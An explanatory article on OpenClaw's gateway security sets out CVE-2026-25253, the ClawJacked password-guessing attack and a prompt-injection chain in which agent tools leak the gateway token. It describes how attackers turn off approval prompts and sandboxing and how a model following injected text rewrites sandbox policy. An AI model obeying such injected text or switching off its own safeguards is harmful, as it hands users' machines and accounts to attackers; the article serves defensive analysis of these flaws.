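# Security flaws in AI agent platforms that take effect before the sandbox does

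## What happens before an agent's sandbox takes effect

An AI agent platform is software that connects a language model to tools, accounts and machines so that the model can act for a user, for instance by answering mail or running commands. Because models make mistakes and strangers can trick them, many platforms offer to run the agent's commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, processes and networks the code inside it can reach. The host is the machine that runs both the platform and its sandbox.

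Before any command reaches the sandbox, someone has to connect to the platform, prove who they are and receive permissions. A pre-sandbox flaw is a weakness in those steps that an attacker can exploit before the sandbox confines them. The worst of these flaws give the attacker control of the platform, including the settings that switch the sandbox on or off.

OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers, is a good example because its developers document each step and outside researchers have studied it in detail. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger created it and has since joined OpenAI (Luz, *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent*, 2026). It first appeared in November 2025 as Clawdbot (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, 2026). It was renamed Moltbot in January 2026 after a trademark dispute, then OpenClaw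 on January 29. By May it had more than 360,000 stars on GitHub.

OpenClaw is built around a gateway, the server that accepts connections, checks identity and passes requests on. The gateway receives messages from chat channels such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. Nodes, which are companion programs on phones and other computers, give the agent access to a camera, a screen or a command line. The gateway is also OpenClaw's control plane, the part of the platform that sets configuration, permissions and policy. OpenClaw also offers an optional container sandbox.

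### One request, from connection to command

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces what happens when a user asks an agent of this kind to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. Suppose the user types this request into OpenClaw's web dashboard.

The dashboard is a page in the user's browser that starts by opening a WebSocket, a lasting two-way connection, to the gateway. By default, the gateway listens only on 127.0.0.1, the loopback address a machine uses to connect to itself. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol* documentation, the gateway first sends a random challenge, and the client's first message must be a request to connect. In that request, the client declares what kind of program it is, requests a role and permissions, and provides a device identity with a signature over the challenge.

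The next step is authentication, which establishes who is connecting. The gateway requires a password or a token. A token is a secret string that proves identity, and it is called a "bearer" token because anyone who has it can use it. The gateway cannot distinguish a copied token from the original.

A second check is pairing, in which a platform accepts a new device as trusted. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, an unfamiliar device needs approval, after which the gateway issues it a device token for later connections. To keep local use smooth, the gateway can automatically approve a direct connection from the same machine, but it still requires the password or token.

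Authorization then determines what the authenticated party may do. OpenClaw does this with scopes, which are named permissions attached to a connection or token. One scope lets a client read status and logs, another lets it send messages and invoke tools, and a third lets it approve new devices. Changing the configuration requires the administrator scope, which includes all the others.

Scopes provide limited protection. OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* describes them as a guardrail among people who already trust each other, and the gateway treats anyone with the shared token or password as a trusted operator. On several of its web endpoints, a caller who presents that secret gets the full default set of scopes even after requesting fewer. Scopes can therefore help contain a badly written script, but they are much less useful against someone who has stolen the shared token.

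The request reaches the language model only at this stage. The platform attaches it to a session and gathers the context: chat history, long-term memory and descriptions of the available tools. It sends all of this to the model, which returns a structured tool call, perhaps to fetch the forecast and then to run a short script that writes the file. The agent runtime, the program that drives this loop, parses the call, carries it out and appends the result to the conversation. It then calls the model again for the next step, and repeats this until the job is done.

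The sandbox takes effect when the script runs. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, a sandboxed tool call runs inside a container, while an unsandboxed one runs directly on the host with full access to files and processes. The runtime handles some calls, such as fetching a web page, within its own process. Everything earlier in the chain happened outside the sandbox too, and OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* states that the gateway process stays on the host. Some products, including Nvidia's NemoClaw, put the whole agent in a sandbox instead, but that approach also has limits.

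### What the sandbox is good at

Suppose the script is malicious, perhaps because the model copied it from a poisoned web page. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* describes the default container profile, under which the script has no network connection and cannot write to the root file system. It runs as an ordinary user, without any of the special privileges that Linux can grant a program. OpenClaw also refuses to expose the usual folders for login keys and cloud credentials to the container. The attacker might spoil the spreadsheet, but would have a hard time stealing the user's keys or installing something permanent. These protections work regardless of how the malicious code got in. The developers say the sandbox is "not a perfect security boundary", but that it limits the damage "when the model does something dumb".

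Sandbox makers use a few standard components. In a container, the operating system's core, called the kernel, gives a group of ordinary processes a private view of files, processes and the network. The container still shares that kernel with the host, so a program inside may be able to escape by triggering a kernel bug. A system-call filter reduces this risk by blocking most of the requests a program can make of the kernel. A virtual machine gives the workload its own kernel, and a microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly. A userspace kernel is an in-between design in which an ordinary program imitates a kernel and passes only a few requests to the real one.

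A sandbox's type doesn't by itself determine how much it exposes. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) counted how many of 14 kernel features associated with past break-outs remained reachable from inside five products. The count was 5 for gVisor, a userspace kernel, 11 for Daytona, a container product, and between 7 (E2B) and 12 (Arrakis) for the microVMs. A reachable feature is not necessarily exploitable, and a program inside a microVM may be reaching only the guest's own kernel, so the counts can't be used to rank the products by safety. They do suggest that configuration matters a good deal within each class.

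All of this assumes that a sandbox is running. By default, OpenClaw's sandbox is off and the agent's commands run on the host without a prompt. Running agents without a sandbox appears to be common elsewhere too. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) reports an informal survey in which fewer than 40% of the 68 respondents who used AI coding agents ran them in a sandbox. Prasakis recruited respondents through a professional network and a university forum and warns against generalizing from the figure. For users without a sandbox, the checks at the gateway are most of the protection against an outsider.

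### Two meanings of "before"

A flaw can take effect before the sandbox does. For example, an attacker who gets through the handshake under a false identity has acted before the platform has handed any command to a container. Similarly, a coding tool can act at startup on the settings in a project folder before the user has agreed to trust that folder.

A flaw can also come before the sandbox in authority, regardless of timing, if it affects the configuration that determines what the sandbox confines. In OpenClaw, one setting controls whether all sessions, all except the main one, or none run in a sandbox. Someone with the administrator scope can change that setting while containers are running and then ask the agent to run a command on the host, without any container malfunctioning.

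The two senses often coincide, since an attacker who gets through the handshake may also get administrator rights, but they can differ. OSV's *OpenClaw*, an advisory in a public vulnerability database, describes a flaw that was late in time but high in authority. Before version 2026.4.20, the guard on the agent's own configuration tool did not protect several settings that belong to the operator, including sandbox policy and gateway authentication. A model influenced by hostile text could make lasting changes to these settings if it had access to that owner-only tool. The advisory rates the flaw as medium, 6.0 on the ten-point CVSS severity scale, and distinguishes it from a remote takeover of the gateway. That seems fair, given the conditions an attack required. Still, the flaw shows that a sandbox may not contain a model that can change the sandbox's policy.

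The hostile text in that case is a prompt injection. An attacker plants instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. The attacker doesn't need an account or a forged identity. The resulting tool calls carry the user's authority because the gateway attributes them to the user's agent. A sandbox helps here by limiting what those calls can do.

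In a sandbox escape, the attacker's code starts inside the restricted environment and breaks out, usually through a bug in the kernel or in the software that enforces the restrictions. The remedy is a better sandbox, but that may not help against a pre-sandbox flaw, because the attack happens before the sandbox takes effect.

OpenClaw's developers make a similar distinction when they sort incoming reports. Under OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, prompt injection counts as a vulnerability only when it comes with a bypass of policy, authentication or the sandbox. The developers put identity first in their order of defense, then scope, then the model, which they assume an attacker can manipulate. This order is sensible because nobody knows how to make the model reliable, but it relies heavily on the identity check.

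Research on agent sandboxes mostly covers what happens after that check. Andronchik and Lokhmakov exclude attacks on the control plane. Prasakis designs for an adversary who already has full privileges inside the sandbox. Pirch and colleagues cover much more of the platform, but they leave out attacks on its web management interface and assume that pairing is secure, arguing that impersonating a trusted party "would trivially break any downstream security mechanism". These limits are reasonable, since no paper can cover everything, but a buyer can't use a good result in such a study to judge the gateway.

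Suwansathit and colleagues sorted 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between January 31 and April 15, 2026. The gateway's WebSocket interface accounted for 121 of them, more than any other part, including 7 critical and 47 high-severity ones. The container boundary accounted for 39. These counts don't measure relative risk, because they partly reflect where researchers choose to look and one design mistake can produce many reports. Still, they show that the steps before the sandbox deserve at least as much attention as the sandbox.

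### How a web page reaches a program on the user's own machine

A gateway that listens only on the loopback address can still be exposed to the internet through the user's browser. Other machines cannot connect to the gateway directly, but the browser runs on the same machine and runs code from every website the user visits.

Browsers normally keep sites apart with the same-origin policy. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011) gives the standard definition of an origin as the combination of scheme (such as https), host name and port number. A script from one origin cannot read data from another unless the other origin's server opts in. Without this rule, any page a user opened could read their bank balance if they were logged in to their bank in the same browser.

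WebSockets are an exception. A WebSocket begins as an ordinary web request, to which the browser adds an Origin header naming the website whose page made the request. The server then decides whether to accept the connection. *The WebSocket Protocol* (Fette and Melnikov, 2011), which defines the standard, advises servers meant for particular sites to verify that header and refuse origins they do not expect. This is only a recommendation, and a server that skips the check will still work in testing. An attacker's page can exploit the missing check to connect using a user's existing login, an attack called cross-site WebSocket hijacking. As Schneider points out in *Cross-Site WebSocket Hijacking (CSWSH)*, the browser is following the rules throughout, so the fix has to be made on the server.

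A script in a normal browser cannot forge the Origin header, but a program outside the browser can set it to any value. The Origin check therefore reliably identifies the calling website only when the request comes from a browser, so it cannot replace a token. A server that uses a token still needs the check, because a page can trick the browser into using a stored secret, and the page's request then arrives with valid credentials.

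Browser makers have begun to restrict web pages' access to local programs. When Luz wrote in February 2026, a public web page could open a WebSocket to a local program in Chrome, Edge and most Firefox configurations without the user seeing anything. Safari blocked unencrypted WebSocket connections from secure pages. In April, Chrome for Developers' *Chrome 147* (2026) announced that such connections would trigger a permission prompt. This is an improvement, but it depends on the browser being up to date and the user understanding the prompt.

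DNS rebinding gets around the same-origin policy by another route. It exploits the fact that an origin contains a name, while the network delivers data to a numerical address. DNS is the system that translates one into the other, and the owner of a name controls the translation. PentesterLab's *Security Glossary* lays the attack out in roughly four steps:

1. The user visits attacker.example. DNS returns the address of the attacker's server, and the browser loads a page containing a script.
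2. The attacker has given that DNS answer a very short lifetime, so it soon expires.
3. The script asks for more data from attacker.example. The browser looks the name up again, and this time the answer is 127.0.0.1.
4. The request goes to a program on the user's own machine. Scheme, name and port are all unchanged, so the browser counts it as the same origin and lets the script read the reply.

A local server can defend itself by checking the request's Host header, which gives the name that the browser was trying to reach. In step four, the header still reads attacker.example, a name that a local program should not accept. W3C's *Security Considerations*, a draft from the web's main standards body, encourages servers that rely on the Origin header to verify Host as well. The server has to compare both headers with a fixed list of expected names. Checking only that they match would not help,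 since both can name the attacker's site after a rebinding. Requiring a token also helps, because browsers store cookies and saved secrets by site name, so a page from attacker.example cannot access those stored by the user's real dashboard.

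## OpenClaw's leaked gateway token (CVE-2026-25253)

Until late January 2026, OpenClaw's web dashboard would send its copy of the gateway token to any address that a link supplied. The gateway accepts a stolen token just as it accepts the original. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) explains how a single visit to a hostile web page could therefore lead to remote code execution (RCE), in which an attacker runs commands of their choice on someone else's machine. depthfirst, whose software scans code for flaws, published the account on February 1. CVE-2026-25253 is the flaw's number in CVE, the public list of known vulnerabilities.

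### Three steps that looked harmless

The dashboard can manage a gateway on the same machine or on another one, so it needs to know the gateway's address. One way to supply the address was to put it in the link that opened the dashboard. depthfirst's scanner followed that address through three files of the dashboard's code:

1. On loading, the dashboard read the gateway address from the link and saved it as the user's new setting.
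2. It immediately connected to the gateway named in its settings.
3. Its first message on the new connection included the token stored in the browser.

Each step has an ordinary purpose. A developer who runs the dashboard on one computer and the gateway on another needs a way to connect them, and OpenClaw's *Control UI (browser)* still documents links that do this. Connecting on load saves the user a click, and the client sends the token in its first message to authenticate.

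The vulnerability came from unchecked assumptions in separate pieces of code. The code that saved the address didn't check that the user had chosen it, and the code that sent the token didn't check that the address belonged to the token's gateway. A reviewer who read one file at a time would have had little reason to object.

The same-origin policy stopped an attacker's page from reading the dashboard's stored token, but it didn't prevent the leak, because the dashboard could read its own token and the attacker only had to get the user's browser to open the dashboard with the wrong gateway address.

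### Getting back into the user's machine

An attacker with the token could log in to any gateway reachable from the internet, read the user's messages, and act in their name. But most people run OpenClaw on their own computer with a loopback-only gateway, which an outsider can't reach even with a valid token.

The depthfirst researcher got around this with a second flaw, which he found himself while following up the scanner's result. The gateway did not check the Origin header on WebSocket connections, so it accepted them from any website. The attacker's page, already open in the user's browser, could therefore connect to the local gateway and authenticate with the token the dashboard had just leaked.

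The full attack therefore used two connections from the victim's browser. The first sent the token to the attacker's server, and the second carried requests from the attacker's page to the local gateway. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), which carries the public advisory, warns that listening only on loopback is no protection because the victim's browser makes the outbound connection. This explains how the attacker could steal the token, but using it against a local gateway also required that the gateway not check the origin of connections.

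An origin check alone would have been an incomplete fix for the same reason. It would have blocked the second connection, but the dashboard would still have leaked tokens, and anyone whose gateway was reachable from the internet would still have been exposed.

An attacker who has only a token can satisfy the device signature check by creating a new device key and signing with it. The pairing requirement doesn't stop them either, because OpenClaw automatically approves local connections.

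### One credential for the agent and its safeguards

The attacker was now connected to the gateway but still faced OpenClaw's safeguards. According to depthfirst, OpenClaw at the time asked the user by default before running dangerous commands, and users could also have commands run inside a container. The project's later documentation describes a default without prompts.

The stolen token let the attacker control both the approval prompts and where commands ran. It carried the administrator scope and the scope for managing command approvals, and the gateway accepted changes to these safeguards through the same interface that the dashboard used for everything else. The researcher's page sent one request to turn off the prompts and another to make commands run directly on the host, then sent a command. By his account, this took milliseconds and the user didn't have to type or approve anything.

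The container and the gateway both worked as designed. The gateway received a valid token with the right scopes and a request to change a setting, just as it does when the owner changes that setting. The attacker's command never entered the sandbox, although depthfirst files this step under "Escaping The Sandbox", so a stronger sandbox, such as a microVM, would have made no difference.

Letting the owner change these settings from the dashboard is reasonable, because the owner has to be able to change them somewhere and the dashboard is convenient. The safeguards were mainly meant to protect the owner from the model, and letting the owner's token switch them off is fine for that purpose, but it means they can't protect the owner from someone who has stolen the token.

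A less powerful token in the browser, one that could send chat messages but not edit settings, would have limited what a thief could do. The thief could still have asked the agent to read the user's mail. But if the user had turned on the approval prompt and the container, any command the agent ran would have needed approval and run inside the container, so the damage it could do would have depended on how good the sandbox was.

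The exploit in *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours* (Branquinho, 2026) reached the same result without the requests to change settings. It connected with the stolen token and sent the agent a chat message asking it to run commands. This works when no safeguard is active. Disabling the safeguards extended the attack to users who had them turned on.

### Discovery and repair

Branquinho works at the security company Ethiack, and his account appeared on January 29, three days before depthfirst's. Ethiack had installed OpenClaw and given the installation's address to Hackian, its automated penetration tester. Hackian started without the source code, but the dashboard's published files included source maps, which let a program reconstruct readable code from the compressed version that browsers run. Hackian used them to determine how the dashboard communicated with the gateway, found that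 a link could replace the gateway address, and detected the token being sent to the new address.

Hackian started at 1:21 p.m. UTC on January 26 and had confirmed the flaw by 3:05 p.m. Branquinho also credits it with finding the missing origin check. He writes that "we" worked out the attack on local installations, so that time probably covers the token theft but not the finished exploit. Two automated tools found the same flaw independently within days, one by reading the code and the other by probing a running copy, and attackers could plausibly have done the same.

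Ethiack reported the flaw that evening and proposed a fix the next day, and the developers merged a fix on January 28. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), lists every version before 2026.1.29 as affected. depthfirst names 2026.1.24-1 as the last vulnerable version, and the two agree if the project published no release in between. The record rates the severity at 8.8 out of 10 and says an attacker needs no prior access, but the user must take some action. In a note dated February 3, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed a proof of concept but no active exploitation.

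After the fix, when a link supplies a new gateway address, the dashboard asks the user to confirm before it connects and sends the token. The fix doesn't protect tokens that had already leaked, and depthfirst advised users who suspected a leak to replace their tokens as well as upgrade.

### What the fix left in place

SonicWall's *From Token Theft to Full System Takeover* compares the patches and finds that version 2026.1.29 added only the prompt. Later updates added origin validation. Until then, any website could still open a connection to a local gateway, though it would have needed to get a token another way.

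The prompt itself was open to clickjacking, in which a hostile page loads another site in an invisible frame and tricks the user into clicking a button there. In a follow-up fix, OpenClaw instructed browsers not to display the dashboard inside other pages. The dashboard also began to ignore gateway addresses in links unless it was running in its own window.

The same change introduced the first origin check, but it applied only to clients that identified themselves as the dashboard or as web chat. Clients choose that label, so a hostile page could pick a different one and skip the check. The developers extended the check to other browser clients in version 2026.2.25, according to Miggo's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4*.

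The other weakness was a rule that accepted any connection whose Origin and Host headers matched. DNS rebinding can get around this rule, though the attacker would still have lacked a token, which limits the danger. OpenClaw's later documentation requires an explicit list of allowed origins for any dashboard not served from loopback. OpenClaw keeps header matching as an optional fallback, which the documentation calls "a dangerous security mode".

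Rapid7's *CVE-2026-26317* describes a similar problem, a missing origin check in the local service that OpenClaw uses to control a web browser. The developers fixed it in version 2026.2.14. According to GitLab's *GHSA-rchv-x836-w7xp* (March 2026), the macOS app also put the gateway token and password in the web address when it opened the dashboard. The dashboard then saved the token in persistent browser storage, where scripts on the page could read it.

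The current design addresses the original mistake more directly than the prompt did. The dashboard keeps a token only for the current browser tab and the selected gateway. If a link names a gateway, the user has to explicitly supply a token or password for it. Tying each credential to its gateway would have prevented the January leak even if the user had clicked through every warning.

The dashboard's documented features still include editing the configuration file and the rules for approving commands, as well as chatting with the agent, the combination that made the leak so damaging. The developers have done more to keep the agent from changing those settings. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), an advisory from May, states that the model "is not a trusted principal" and describes a fix that rejects all but permitted kinds of configuration changes by the agent. That restriction does not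 apply to a stolen operator token with full scopes.

### A similar chain that starts with the model

Suwansathit and colleagues describe a related attack in which the token leaks through the agent's tools rather than the dashboard. Each of its three stages exploits an assumption that seemed safe in normal use.

The first stage was in the code that sends outgoing messages. A caller could specify which gateway to contact, and the code passed the address on without restriction. This was safe only if callers were trustworthy, but a caller could be an agent acting on hostile text. The patch makes the code ignore a supplied address on these paths and use the configured gateway.

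The token then leaked through one of the agent's tools, which also accepted a gateway address and sent the token to any gateway it connected to. The developers had relied on convention to keep the address within safe hosts, but nothing enforced it. The patched tool checks the address and connects only to the local gateway or a remote gateway the operator has configured.

In the final stage, the attacker used the stolen token to rewrite the approval policy. OpenClaw's general route for sending commands to nodes also accepted changes to the list of programs a node may run without asking. This assumed that anyone allowed to run commands should also be allowed to change the rules about them. Once the attacker's program was on the list, the next command would run with the host's full privileges. OpenClaw's patch, *fix(gateway): block node.invoke exec approvals*, blocks policy changes on this route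 and directs them to a dedicated one.

Suwansathit and colleagues call the result a complete "unauthenticated" path to remote code execution, which is probably too strong. According to OSV's *GHSA-g6q9-8fvw-f7rf* (2026), the advisory for the unrestricted address, an attacker must be able to trigger the relevant tool calls. Typically only authenticated operators and trusted automation can do that, and the advisory calls this "not a drive-by issue". A prompt injection might trigger the call, but only if the agent has the tool and obeys the injected text. The advisory also expects the connection to fail in the common case and doesn't mention a stolen token, whereas Suwansathit and colleagues argue that the connection attempt alone is enough to capture the token.

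Two of the paper's advisory numbers also don't match the flaws it describes. It labels the agent-tool flaw with the advisory number of CVE-2026-25253, but the code change it cites belongs to the separate OSV advisory, which covers versions up to 2026.2.13. The number it gives for the final stage leads to GCVE's *GHSA-GV46-4XFQ-JV58* (2026), which describes a neighboring flaw. That flaw let a client mark its own command as already approved, and the node accepted this without checking. The attack needed only a device token with ordinary write scope, so withholding administrator rights would not have stopped it. The fix, in version 2026.2.14, ties each approval to a recorded request and to the device that made it.

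Suwansathit and colleagues recommend handling approval policy in general through a separate protocol that requires more trust than running commands does. The patch to the command route only partly achieves this. depthfirst's exploit turned off the prompts through the gateway's own approval settings, not the node route, and a token with the right scopes can still change those settings.

CVE-2026-25253 is also easy to confuse with ClawJacked, a later flaw that Oasis Security found. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba et al., 2026) summarizes the Oasis finding as a malicious web page hijacking a local agent during ordinary browsing, which would describe either flaw. In ClawJacked, the page guessed the gateway's password instead of stealing a token. The fix came in version 2026.2.25, about a month after the fix for CVE-2026-25253.

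## How any website could reach a local OpenClaw gateway

The January attack, CVE-2026-25253, depended on a stolen token. On February 26, 2026, Luz, who leads research at the identity-security company Oasis Security, published an attack that needs no token if the user has protected the gateway with a password. A web page connects to the gateway on the visitor's own machine and guesses passwords until one works. Press reports such as TechRadar's *'A human-chosen password doesn't stand a chance'* call the attack, CVE-2026-32025, ClawJacked.

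*OpenClaw Vulnerability* (Luz, 2026) describes a demonstration of the whole attack. When a browser opened an unrelated website, a script on the page guessed the gateway password, connected with full permissions and exchanged messages with the user's agent, without the user seeing any sign of it.

### Three exemptions for local programs

The gateway had a defense against each step of this attack, but it exempted some or all local programs from each one.

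The first defense was the origin check that the developers had added after the January leak. It covered only clients that identified themselves as the dashboard or web chat. According to Luz, the developers left out the other clients by design, because those don't run in a browser and an origin check seemed unnecessary for them. The real command-line tool does run outside the browser, but a script on a web page could claim to be that tool, and the gateway then ignored the header naming the attacker's site.

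The second defense was pairing, but as in the January attack, the gateway automatically approved a new device identity from the same machine without notifying the user.

The third was a limit on failed passwords, which normally imposes a five-minute lockout after ten failures within 60 seconds. The limiter skipped loopback connections and did not record their failures. According to OpenClaw's *Rate limiting*, this exemption, which still exists in a narrower form, prevents a lockout of the owner's own command-line sessions.

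Any one of these defenses, if effective, would have disrupted the attack. An origin check on every browser connection would have prevented the page from logging in. A working limit on password attempts would have made guessing very slow. If new devices had needed approval, an attacker who guessed the password would still have had to wait for the user to approve the device.

### A browser tab is both local and remote

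All three exemptions were based on the assumption that anything running on the user's machine could be trusted. The gateway treated a client as local if its connection came from a loopback address.

A browser tab passes this test because the browser runs on the user's machine, so its connections to the gateway come from 127.0.0.1, just like those of the command-line tool. For web security, though, which site supplied the code matters far more than where the browser runs. A script from a hostile site is remote and untrusted even when it runs on the user's own processor, and the loopback address doesn't show who wrote it.

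The gateway could have recognized that a connection came from a web page by checking the Origin header, which arrives with the connection and can't be forged by a page's script. The eventual fix relies on this. Luz writes that the gateway "has no way to distinguish" a browser from a legitimate local tool, but that is true only if the gateway looks at the network address alone.

The header does not protect against malicious software already running on the machine. That is a harder problem, because such software can forge the header and may be able to read the user's files, perhaps including the gateway's own configuration. Trusting local programs is a defensible choice for a personal assistant, but OpenClaw mistakenly extended that trust to every website the user visited. Other local servers for agents have made the same mistake.

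### How long the guessing took

In the Oasis lab, a script in an ordinary browser made more than 300 password guesses a second. Each guess included a new connection, the gateway's challenge, a device signature and the password exchange.

The table shows how long an attacker would need to try every password in a list. One column assumes 300 guesses a second with no limit, and the other two apply the gateway's normal limit.

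| Passwords on the list | No limit | Ten tries, then a five-minute lockout | Nine tries a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 seconds | 45 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 10,000 | 33 seconds | 3.5 days | 18.5 hours |
| 100,000 | 5.6 minutes | 35 days | 7.7 days |

The last column is there because the limit counts failures within a 60-second window. An attacker who kept to nine tries a minute should never trigger the lockout, so the limit is somewhat weaker than the lockout alone suggests. It would still have stopped most attacks of this kind, because the page has to stay open the whole time and far fewer people leave a hostile tab open for 18 hours than for 33 seconds.

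Guessing a long random token is impractical with or without the limit. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* suggests a secret of 64 random hexadecimal characters. Trying all of the roughly 10^77 possible values at 300 guesses a second would take about 10^67 years. Even eight random lower-case letters would take up to 22 years to guess. The attack worked because people tend to pick passwords that are already on password lists. Luz's remark that a human-chosen password "does not stand a chance" is right about those passwords, but too strong for a long, unusual passphrase.

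The attack required a guessable password, which limits who was exposed. OpenClaw's setup now generates a token by default, even for a gateway that only local programs can reach, so users have to choose password mode themselves. Luz doesn't say how many had done so. In his shorter account, Luz says "any website" could take over an agent with no user interaction, but he omits that the user had to visit the page and have a guessable password.

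The developers' advisory, listed in OSV, more cautiously describes the flaw as "serious, but conditional". It lists the conditions: a gateway reachable on loopback, password mode, a visit to the attacker's page and a password weak enough to guess. It also distinguishes the flaw from remote code execution against a gateway exposed to the internet.

The severity scores differ, partly because of the same question of what counts as local. The flaw scores 7.5 out of 10 on version 3 of the CVSS scale. On version 4, the advisory classes the attack as local and gives it 5.7. NVD's *CVE-2026-32025 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, shows a second version 4 score, 7.5, from the security company VulnCheck, which classes the attack as coming over the network. The two version 4 scores also differ on the privileges an attacker needs and the harm that follows. VulnCheck's classification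 seems better, since the attacker can be anywhere in the world and needs no account on the victim's machine.

### What the password unlocked

Once the script had guessed the password, it had administrator rights. Luz lists the gateway functions this opened up, which fall into several kinds:

- **Conversations:** reading the full history of any session, sending the agent new prompts and interrupting its replies.
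- **Configuration:** reading the gateway's settings, with the secrets themselves blanked out, and changing them, including the choice of AI provider and the security settings.
- **Devices:** listing every connected phone and computer, approving further devices, replacing device tokens and sending commands to nodes.
- **Agents and schedules:** creating agents, rewriting the files that hold an agent's identity and memory, and adding scheduled jobs.
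- **Messages and web access:** sending messages as the user's bot through services such as Telegram or Slack, and routing web requests through a connected browser.
- **Safeguards and software:** changing the rules by which nodes approve commands, installing add-on skills and triggering an update of the gateway.
- **Monitoring:** reading application logs, along with records of usage and cost.

A container would have limited very little of this. It confines the commands the agent runs inside it, so it could have helped if the attacker had asked the agent to run something. But the gateway carries out most other functions itself, outside the container, so an attacker could have read old conversations or messaged the user's colleagues without the agent running any command.

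A scheduled job's commands might run inside the container, but the job would stay on the schedule after the user closed the hostile page. A changed memory file could also keep influencing the agent after that. Commands sent to a node run on the node's own machine, which a container on the gateway's machine doesn't protect. The node has its own rules about which commands are allowed, but the attacker could change those too. With access to the security settings, the attacker could also make commands run outside the container.

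Luz concludes that for a developer with typical integrations, the attack amounted to a full compromise of the workstation. That seems fair once the attacker has the password, although the extent of the harm depends on what the user has connected.

OpenClaw has since given administrators a more direct route to the host. According to its *Configuration — gateway*, the dashboard can open a terminal on the host, and this is on by default. The gateway blocks the terminal for agents whose sandbox mode covers all sessions, but someone with administrator rights can normally change that mode.

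The same documentation describes a stronger option for teams. An operator can define a role whose new sessions must run in a sandbox, and people with that role can't turn the requirement off. This requires the gateway to identify each person, which it can't do if it relies on one shared password, so the role would not have helped here.

### The fix and the exemptions that remain

The developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.25, released less than 24 hours after Oasis reported it. Paganini (2026), in *ClawJacked flaw exposed OpenClaw users to data theft*, gives the fixed version as 2026.2.26, but the advisory and Oasis both give 2026.2.25.

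The fix closed all three gaps for browsers. The gateway now checks the origin of direct browser connections regardless of the client type they declare. It limits failed password attempts from web pages, even over loopback. It also no longer silently pairs browser clients other than the dashboard, so a page that got past the other two checks would still need the user's approval.

OpenClaw still trusts local programs outside the browser much as it did before. By default, the gateway pairs with them automatically when they run on the same machine, and it doesn't lock them out for wrong passwords. It delays its responses to repeated failures, but OpenClaw warns that this won't stop an attacker who can open many local connections in parallel, because the gateway compares the password before it applies the delay. The documentation treats the ability to connect over loopback as a trust boundary.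 Users who want stricter controls can require approval for every new device and turn off the loopback exemption from lockouts.

The new limit for browsers counts failures separately for each website, so a hostile page can't lock out the user's dashboard by deliberately getting the password wrong. However, an attacker with many site names would get a separate allowance for each. This matters mainly if the origin check fails, since it should reject those sites anyway.

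The limiter had another flaw for about a month. GCVE's *CVE-2026-41333* (2026) describes how an attacker could bypass it by including a fake device token in the login, which again allowed rapid guessing of weak shared passwords. The developers fixed this in version 2026.3.31. A strong secret would have protected the user from both flaws, and OpenClaw's security audit now warns about any token or password shorter than 24 characters.

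### What browsers allowed in early 2026

ClawJacked also depended on browsers allowing public websites to connect to local programs. Browser makers were already restricting these connections, mainly to prevent tracking. *Cleaning Up Local Mess*, the summary of a FOSDEM talk on Firefox's new protections, reports that in June 2025 researchers caught scripts from Meta and Yandex using local connections to track millions of Android users.

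Browser makers are addressing this with a proposed standard called Local Network Access. It sorts addresses into three groups: the public internet, the local network and the user's own machine. A page needs the user's permission to connect to an address in a more private group than its own. MDN's *Local network access* lists WebSockets among the connection types the standard covers, but browsers didn't apply it to every type at once.

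Chrome and Edge introduced the prompt in October 2025, in versions 142 and 143, but only for ordinary web requests. Chrome for Developers (2025) listed WebSockets among the known limitations. Browsers also have an older rule against mixed content (unencrypted connections from an encrypted page), but Chrome and Edge exempted loopback addresses, so the rule didn't stop the attack either.

Firefox began its own rollout in January 2026 with version 147. According to Mozilla's *Control personal device and local network permissions in Firefox*, the rollout in standard releases included only people who had set tracking protection to Strict. Luz writes that Firefox's checks covered WebSockets for those users, but this may be wrong. The Mozilla developer smayya, in *[LNA] Enable LNA Restrictions for Websockets*, later described a change to make WebSockets follow the normal rules "instead of being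 skipped". Unless Mozilla had switched the WebSocket checks on earlier and then off again, even users in Strict mode had no protection against this attack.

Safari had no permission prompt, but it blocked the attack from encrypted pages because it applies the mixed-content rule to loopback addresses too.

### Present rules on local connections

Chrome, Edge and Firefox now require the user's permission before a public website can open a WebSocket to a local program. Chrome's change came with version 147, which began rolling out on April 7, 2026, according to QZ, whose printing software relies on such connections. The prompt is for permission to "Access other apps and services on this device". Visualware, which makes network-testing software, says the change also applies to Edge, Brave, Opera and other browsers built on Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome.

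Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026), the developers' discussion of the change, reports a figure of roughly 0.1% on Chrome's usage counter for WebSocket connections to local addresses. Some of those connections came from websites checking for fraud, so the number of sites that really need them is probably lower. Chrome also blocks all local connections from pages that are not secure. The new rule covers Chrome on Android but not WebView, the component that Android apps use to show web pages.

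Mozilla's *Firefox Release Notes* (2026) announced that Firefox 153, released on July 21, applied the restrictions to all users by default. Version 154, which MDN's *Firefox 154 release notes for developers* (2026) dates to August 18, extended them to WebSockets.

Safari still relies on the mixed-content rule, which happens to stop the ClawJacked connection. The rule is meant to keep unencrypted content out of encrypted pages, so it doesn't apply to a page that is itself unencrypted. WebKit, the project behind Safari's browser engine, has had an open request for a permission system since 2023 (Reno, *Implement Local Network Access*).

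Developers have argued about this for years. Mohanathas (2017), in *Don't treat loopback addresses … as mixed content*, asked WebKit to exempt loopback addresses from mixed-content blocking, as Chrome does. Companies with local helper programs supported him. Luca Cipriani of Arduino, which makes programmable circuit boards, pointed out that attackers could get around Safari's block by using a plain http site. He also wrote that the block had forced Arduino to install its own security certificates on users' machines, which he considered a worse risk.

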